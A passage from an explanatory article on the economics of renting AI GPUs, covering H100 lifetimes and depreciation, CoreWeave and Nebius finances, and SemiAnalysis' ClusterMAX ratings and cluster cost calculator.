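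Customers who do keep paying can also push down rental prices. According to Cheah, many startups in 2023 committed to three to five years at more than $4 an hour, typically paying 50% to 100% upfront. Some later had no use for the GPUs and sublet them for whatever they could get. The original owners were still paid, but anyone renting out H100s by the hour had to compete with the sublet prices.

### How long does a GPU earn money?

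Arguments about GPU lifetimes often mix up three lengths of time. Physical life ends when the chip breaks or is no longer worth repairing. Earning life ends when the rent no longer covers the cost of keeping the chip running. The depreciation period is an accounting choice that changes reported profit but not cash flow, apart from any effect on tax.

The table below shows the difference for the $1.70 server. In the two middle columns, only the accounting changes, while the last column assumes that the server actually stops earning after the given number of years.

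| Years | Depreciation per year | Profit per year before interest and tax | IRR if earnings stop then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $62,500 | $10,400 | 6% |
| 5 | $50,000 | $22,900 | 14% |
| 6 | $41,700 | $31,200 | 19% |
| 8 | $31,300 | $41,600 | 24% |

A company can quadruple this server's reported profit by depreciating it over eight years instead of four, even if rental income stays the same. If the server then stops earning money after four years, the company has to write off the remaining half of the purchase price.

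In December 2023 Patel and Nishball wrote that CoreWeave had been pitching eight-year lifecycles, and called the math "utter nonsense". By 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, financial analysts were criticizing neoclouds and hyperscalers for using six years, because most people in the market expected rents to fall steeply as Blackwell spread.

The critics could be right even if GPUs never wear out. At 80% utilization, an H100 covers its hosting costs at any rent above $0.40 an hour, so it could keep earning for a very long time. But an owner with limited power also has to consider what else could use that power. In SemiAnalysis' DeepSeek R1 test, the GB200 processed about eight times as many tokens per kilowatt as the H100, though the test may somewhat overstate the newer racks' advantage. Once an owner can get enough new chips, running them on the power used by the H100s could earn more, so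 it may be profitable to scrap H100s that still work.

Power is scarce enough for this to matter. CoreWeave had more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract in the third quarter of 2026 but only about 1.7 gigawatts running, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026).

The reply is that customers have kept paying for old chips, as the H100 renewals at original rates showed. Some of the early 2026 renewals run through 2028. CoreWeave's management said on an earnings call that its Hopper and Ampere GPUs were priced 30% to 50% higher in the third quarter than in the second. Ampere, the generation before Hopper, dates from 2020. However, Global Data Center Hub notes that CoreWeave does not publish a price index that would confirm the increase.

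The renewals suggest that four years is too short a life for many H100s. An H100 installed in 2023 and rented through 2028 will have earned rent for at least five years. Six years is plausible, but no H100 is that old yet, and the strongest evidence comes from a shortage, when customers took whatever they could find. An eight-year life is untested. SemiAnalysis argued in April 2026 that higher rents extend the useful life of GPUs, although its model still uses four years.

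### CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda

SemiAnalysis's March 2025 analysis of CoreWeave's returns is behind a paywall. Company accounts are a poor substitute because they mix servers that have been earning revenue for years with servers still being installed. They do show whether the business as a whole earns enough to pay its interest.

The table covers the third quarter of 2026. The customer shares come from *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). Nebius's operating profit and interest come from *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (金融界, 2026). Most of its other figures come from *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026). CoreWeave's other results come from Dina and Global Data Center Hub.

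| | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | $0.98 billion |
| Growth in a year | 168% | 571% |
| Contracted future revenue | $132.5 billion | $38.7 billion |
| Cash spent on equipment | $9.4 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Operating profit | $207 million | $50 million |
| Interest | $846 million | $113 million |
| Net loss | $709 million | $38 million |
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 30% | 33% |
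| Depreciation period | 6 years (2025 prospectus) | 5 years (used for its 2027 profit target) |

CoreWeave's operating profit covered only a quarter of its interest. It had $46.9 billion of debt at an average cost of 7.9%, and expected interest to exceed $1 billion in the fourth quarter. The shortfall is partly because a company growing this fast borrows for servers before they earn anything. Its capex for the quarter, including equipment it had not yet paid for in cash, was $14.5 billion, about four times its revenue.

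The operating profit also depends on the depreciation period. Depreciating servers over five years instead of six would add about $83 million to quarterly depreciation for every $10 billion of servers. With $25 billion of servers, the added depreciation would eliminate the $207 million profit.

CoreWeave gets 98% of its revenue from customer commitments, so idle GPUs are a smaller worry than customers who can't pay. Two customers supplied 54% of its revenue in the quarter. CoreWeave identifies them only by letter, and the letters can change between filings, so outsiders can't easily judge their credit. Sean warns that a fall in one letter's share doesn't necessarily mean a particular customer is leaving.

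CoreWeave also increasingly relies on those customers for funding. In the third quarter they paid it $2.1 billion in advance, more than its operating cash flow of just under $2 billion, and it expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. The company says that at current yields it will issue no more unsecured debt at the parent level through 2027. It has also arranged a $2.6 billion loan designed for shorter contracts, which bring in more while rents are high but leave lenders less certain about later years.

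Nebius is closer to breaking even. Without a one-time charge of $49.5 million for converting bonds into shares, it would have made a small profit instead of a loss. It aims to break even before tax in the fourth quarter of 2027.

On qualifying deals that Nebius signed in the third quarter, customers' prepayments covered more than 100% of the related capex, up from 50–60% a quarter earlier. The deals are worth over $25 million a year per megawatt. If all that power went to GB300s, at SemiAnalysis' figure of about 480 GPUs per megawatt, the rent would be about $6 per GPU-hour, well above the $2.31 an hour that a GB300 costs a hyperscaler to own. This is a rough estimate because Nebius doesn't say which chips the deals cover.

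Nebius also estimates that contracts of one to three years now pay back in 19 months, down from 22. It bases this on revenue, apparently without subtracting running costs. By the same measure, the illustrative H100 server pays back in 31 months at $1.70 and 23 months at $2.35. Subtracting hosting costs lengthens these to 41 and 27 months.

Nebius signed two of its big contracts in 2025. The one with Microsoft was worth $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion, according to TechInformed, and the one with Meta was worth about $3 billion over five years. These contracts are safer than ones with a young AI lab because both customers have other large businesses to pay from. But Nebius still has to deliver, and some of the data center space it rents from others has been delayed to the first half of 2027, though it says the customer contracts remain in force. It plans to spend $40 billion to $45 billion on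 capex in 2027, more than three times the $12 billion to $13 billion of revenue it forecasts for that year.

Lambda has disclosed much less. In November 2025 it announced a multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft and raised more than $1.5 billion from investors, but the announcements did not give its profit, debt or depreciation period. SemiAnalysis lists it among the providers that successfully offer a lot of on-demand and spot capacity. Lambda can raise prices for that capacity quickly in a shortage, but that part of its business would be hurt first if GPUs became plentiful.

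## What do the ClusterMAX ratings add to the price per hour?

A customer can pay two clouds the same rent and get quite different amounts of work done, because one cloud's servers fail more often or its engineers take longer to fix them. SemiAnalysis rates clouds on such differences in its ClusterMAX system, and since April 2026 it has offered a free calculator that converts them into dollars. Under the calculator's assumptions, a cluster for one very large training run costs 15% more at a Silver-rated cloud than at a Gold-rated one charging the same rent. For inference on single servers, the difference is under 1%.

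### How SemiAnalysis rates a cloud

SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* lists ten criteria for rating providers: security, lifecycle, orchestration (the software that assigns jobs to servers), storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability. The testers run real jobs on each provider's machines, from checks of single GPUs to training across many servers. They also read the provider's documentation and service commitments, and interview customers. The latest edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), reports that they had spoken to well over 200 users by September 2026.

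The medal tiers are Platinum, Gold, Silver and Bronze, and Bronze is the lowest that SemiAnalysis directly recommends. "Underperforming" clouds have at least one serious fault they could fix quickly, such as lacking a security certificate or regularly charging customers while the hardware is down. "Unavailable" means SemiAnalysis can't test the service, for example because it has sold out. The latest edition added a "Participation Ribbon" below Bronze for 15 providers that do the bare minimum.

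The tests found serious security and reliability problems at some providers. The April update in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) describes faulty network settings at FPT Smart Cloud, in Vietnam, that let the testers see every other customer on the network. At Ori, the testers simulated a hardware failure and waited 18 hours without getting an alert or a replacement server. Amazon's cloud detected simulated failures in under two minutes and replaced the servers in under 20.

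SemiAnalysis grades each provider relative to its peers, so a cloud can lose a tier without getting worse. It gave medals to 37 clouds in November 2025 but only 19 in September 2026, after raising its standards. Pricing is also one of the criteria, so a tier doesn't measure quality alone.

### CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda

| | March 2025 (1.0) | November 2025 (2.0) | April 2026 (2.1) | September 2026 (3.0) |
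|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Platinum | Platinum | Platinum | Platinum |
| Nebius | Gold | Gold | Gold | Platinum |
| Lambda | Silver | Silver | Silver | Silver |

The March 2025 standings come from Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. The April 2026 column contains little new information because SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.1* mainly added providers and did not retest every provider.

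Nebius earned its promotion partly through one test. *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave* (Scott, 2026) reports that researchers deliberately caused a fault in one of Nebius's Nvidia racks. The system flagged the problem at once and restored the server in eight hours and 40 minutes without human help, while other racks of the same type needed someone to step in.

Nanos and colleagues also point out that Nebius can now consistently charge more than others. This is weaker evidence of quality than it would be in a normal market, because they write in the same article that the supply of GPUs "has gone to zero", and even a mediocre cloud can charge a lot in a shortage.

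### The renter's total cost

The first edition of ClusterMAX appeared together with SemiAnalysis' analysis of H100 rents and cluster returns, but it did not give each tier a dollar value. The April 2026 article does this by adding up everything a customer pays for a cluster. Five of the eight items appear on the cloud's bill:

- rent for the GPUs
- storage
- networking, such as fees for moving data out of the cloud
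- the control plane, meaning the extra machines that manage the cluster
- support

The other three are costs the customer bears without seeing them listed:

- lost goodput, where goodput is the useful work a cluster completes after failures, restarts and idle time
- setup, including the engineers' time and the rent paid before the cluster works properly
- debugging

Unlike ownership cost, this total starts from the rent, which includes the cloud provider's profit. The rents also link the two calculations, since SemiAnalysis takes them from its paid rental-price data and the AI Cloud TCO Model. The calculator's defaults date from August 2025.

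One month of paid setup adds about 3% to the rent over a three-year contract, but 33% over a three-month one.

### What failures cost

Suppose a cluster has 5,184 GPUs and each GPU fails once per 25,000 hours on average. Something then fails every 4.8 hours, or about 149 times in a 30-day month. A large training job uses thousands of GPUs in lockstep, so one failure can stop all of them. The share of the cluster's time lost is roughly

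hours lost per failure × GPUs in the job ÷ GPU-hours between failures.

If each failure stops a 4,096-GPU job for half an hour, one failure per 25,000 GPU-hours loses 0.5 × 4,096 ÷ 25,000, or about 8%, of the job's GPU time. At one failure per 15,000 GPU-hours, the loss is about 14%. A 64-GPU job would lose only 0.13% at the lower failure rate, because each failure stops only 64 GPUs.

This arithmetic, which follows SemiAnalysis' formulas, somewhat overstates the loss for the big job because it assumes that every failure in the cluster stops the job, although a fifth of the GPUs aren't used for it. If failures are spread evenly and those outside the job don't interrupt it, the loss falls from 8% to about 6.5%.

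The time lost to each failure depends on how the job recovers. Most training jobs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, and restart from the latest one after a failure. A job that saves once an hour loses half an hour of work per failure on average, plus the time needed to notice the failure and restart.

With a cold spare, the job must also wait until the provider repairs or replaces the broken server. A hot spare is a working server on standby, so the job can restart on it and only the GPUs disabled by the fault have to wait for the repair. Top providers keep 2–6% of their servers in reserve for this.

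Fault-tolerant software goes further and keeps the job going without a return to the last checkpoint. Nanos and colleagues compare three versions, each of which has a price:

- TorchFT, which is free, stops only the group of GPUs around the failure while the other groups carry on. It ran more than 10% slower in early tests.
- Amazon's version keeps spare copies of the model's parts on other GPUs. It recovers in under two minutes, compared with 15 for a restart, but uses memory that the job could otherwise have had.
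- TorchPass, a commercial product, moves work from a failing server to an idle one. It doesn't slow the job down, but the customer has to pay for the license and the idle servers.

The next table applies SemiAnalysis' formulas to the 4,096-GPU job with one failure per 25,000 GPU-hours. It assumes noticing a failure takes 15 minutes, restarting takes 10, using fault-tolerant software to switch to a spare takes 5, and repairs take an hour. These inputs are illustrative, and the losses exclude idle spares and slower software.

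| Method of recovery | Time the whole job loses per failure | Share of cluster time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, cold spare | 115 minutes | 31% |
| Checkpoint, hot spare | 55 minutes | 15% |
| Fault-tolerant software | 20 minutes | 6% |

An hour is optimistic for a cold spare, since such repairs typically take hours or days. Even Nebius' automatic recovery took nearly twice the 4.8 hours between failures in this example. A job that waited that long after each failure would hardly ever run, so a guaranteed supply of hot spares is worth paying for.

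### Three clusters compared

Nanos and colleagues compare the average Gold cloud, Silver cloud and hyperscaler on three kinds of work. All three comparisons assume a three-year contract.

| | Large pretraining | Research | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 5,184 GB300s | 2,048 B200s | 512 H200s |
| GPUs in a typical job | 4,096 | 64 | 8 |
| Hourly rent, Gold and Silver | $4.00 | $2.40 | equal, at the market's 25th percentile |
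| Hourly rent, hyperscaler | $4.00 | $3.10 | around the 50th percentile |
| Hyperscaler's total cost relative to Gold | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.59 |
| Silver's total cost relative to Gold | 1.15 | 1.15 | under 1.01 |

SemiAnalysis based its assumed failure rates on hands-on tests and customer interviews. For research and inference, it assumes one failure per 25,000 GPU-hours on Gold clouds and hyperscalers and one per 15,000 on Silver clouds, with a similar gap for pretraining. Gold clouds and hyperscalers take 15 minutes to notice a failure, while Silver clouds take an hour. SemiAnalysis said in April that it still planned to collect real-world failure data, and asked customers to contribute theirs.

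For pretraining, the hyperscaler's extra 10% comes mainly from support fees and setup. SemiAnalysis assumes the customer pays for a month of tuning before the cluster is ready, and that two engineers, each costing $200,000 a year, then spend a week every month debugging the network. It calls the engineering effort a critical assumption, and a team that already knows Amazon's network well might need much less.

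The Silver cloud's extra 15% comes mostly from lost goodput. The Silver cluster loses 20.9% of its time, compared with 6.1% on the Gold cloud. Part of this gap comes from the customer's software, because SemiAnalysis assumes that the Gold customer uses TorchPass or something similar while the Silver customer restarts from checkpoints. But TorchPass isn't exclusive to Gold clouds, and SemiAnalysis tested it on Google's. If the Silver customer also used it and noticed failures within 15 minutes, the formulas would give a loss of about 10%.

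The 20.9% also doesn't match the stated inputs. Taking an hour to notice each failure and 15 minutes to restart would use up about 35% of the cluster's time, before counting work lost since the last checkpoint. The published figure fits a loss of 45 minutes per failure, so the calculation seems to have used a shorter detection time. Using the full hour would raise the Silver cloud's extra cost well above 15%.

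The calculator also makes the gap look smaller by adding only the rent for the lost hours to the bill. A customer who still has to finish the training run must rent replacement hours, and some of those will be lost too. Per useful hour, the $4.00 rent becomes $4.26 on the Gold cloud and $5.06 on the Silver one, a 19% gap before storage, setup or debugging.

For research, the Silver cloud is again 15% more expensive, mostly because of its 25 petabytes of fast storage. SemiAnalysis assumes that Gold clouds give large discounts on this storage and Silver clouds don't. A customer who negotiated the same discount from a Silver cloud would save most of the 15%. Reliability adds little to the gap because research jobs are small, so failures waste less than 1% of the cluster's time at every provider.

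The hyperscaler's 61% also comes mainly from price. It charges $3.10 per GPU-hour plus 10% for orchestration software, so its GPUs alone cost 42% more than Gold's.

When a server running inference fails, the software sends its requests to another one, so the customer loses only that server until it is repaired. SemiAnalysis assumes that a Silver cloud takes eight hours to repair it, but the failures add only about 0.5% to the total cost. Companies that serve models on single servers can therefore use cheap clouds with little risk that failures will raise their costs much.

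These results suggest how large a discount a customer should ask for. A Silver cloud would have to be about 13% cheaper to match the Gold one for pretraining, at roughly $3.50 instead of $4.00. For inference, almost any discount would be enough.

As a rough comparison, SemiAnalysis's November 2025 review put CoreWeave's rents about 10–15% above those of direct competitors such as Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda. If CoreWeave is at least as reliable as the average Gold cloud, a premium of that size over a Silver competitor like Lambda could pay for itself in pretraining, but it would be hard to justify for single-server inference. None of the three comparisons includes a Platinum cloud, so they don't show whether CoreWeave is worth more than a Gold one.

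In the default example of SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, the Gold cloud charges less than the Silver one, although SemiAnalysis says its findings explain why Gold clouds can charge more or win deals at equal prices. With 4,096 GPUs, the rent works out to $1.84 per GPU-hour on the Gold cloud and $2.00 on the Silver one. The Silver cloud costs 12% more in total, and the higher rent accounts for about 70% of that difference, while lost goodput accounts for only 14%.

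A provider's tier may also change before the contract ends. The Gold cloud in these comparisons was a blend of Nebius, Fluidstack and Crusoe. Five months later, none of them was still rated Gold. Nebius had moved up to Platinum, Crusoe had dropped to Bronze, and Fluidstack had become Unavailable. A customer signing for three years should care more about the contract's terms on spares and repairs than about the provider's tier.

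### How independent is SemiAnalysis?

In the first edition of ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis said that its pay does not depend on the ratings. However, the companies it covers are often its clients, according to Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), which put its expected revenue for the year at more than $100 million. High ratings are also valuable to the clouds that receive them. CoreWeave advertises its Platinum rating on a page that also features a conversation with Patel.

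The tie most relevant to the cost comparisons is the study that Nebius commissioned from SemiAnalysis, which models the same three kinds of work. The two companies also presented the calculator together in a webinar in May 2026. The free part of SemiAnalysis' April article contains the method and all three comparisons but does not mention a commission. Nebius does not say when it commissioned the study, so SemiAnalysis may have done the paid work before or after the article. SemiAnalysis does not appear to have commented publicly on the arrangement.

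The commissioned results differ from the published ones, and not always in Nebius' favor. At equal rents, Silver clouds were 4–8% more expensive than Nebius, a smaller gap than the 15% SemiAnalysis published for pretraining. Amazon was 9% more expensive at equal rents, close to the published 10% for the average hyperscaler. At market rents, however, the gap with Amazon reached 113%, versus at most 61% in the April article. Some difference is natural because Nebius' version compares two named companies instead of averages.

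Patel also has personal investments in some of the companies that SemiAnalysis rates. He set up an investment vehicle to raise money for Fluidstack, which held a Gold rating at the time of Wallstreetcn's report. A former employee alleged in a lawsuit that Patel had asked him to put internal information about Fluidstack into SemiAnalysis' research and had fired him for refusing. Patel countersued, saying he had fired the employee for misconduct. Both sides declined to comment on the litigation.

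Patel responds to the concern about favoritism by saying that Prime Intellect, another cloud he has invested in, got only a Bronze. The September ratings also give him some support, because Fluidstack lost its Gold rating and Microsoft's Azure dropped to Silver even though Microsoft had donated hardware to InferenceX.

The firm's written safeguards cover only part of the problem. SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies* restrict staff from trading hundreds of securities related to chips and AI, and require a qualified supervisor to review research for institutional investors before publication. The review doesn't extend to the newsletter, where SemiAnalysis publishes ClusterMAX. The policies also don't mention stakes in private companies such as Fluidstack.

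The calculator is easier to check than the ratings because SemiAnalysis published the formulas and lets users change the inputs. A customer with its own failure records can use them to replace the assumed rates, and can ask a cloud provider for actual repair times before signing a contract.
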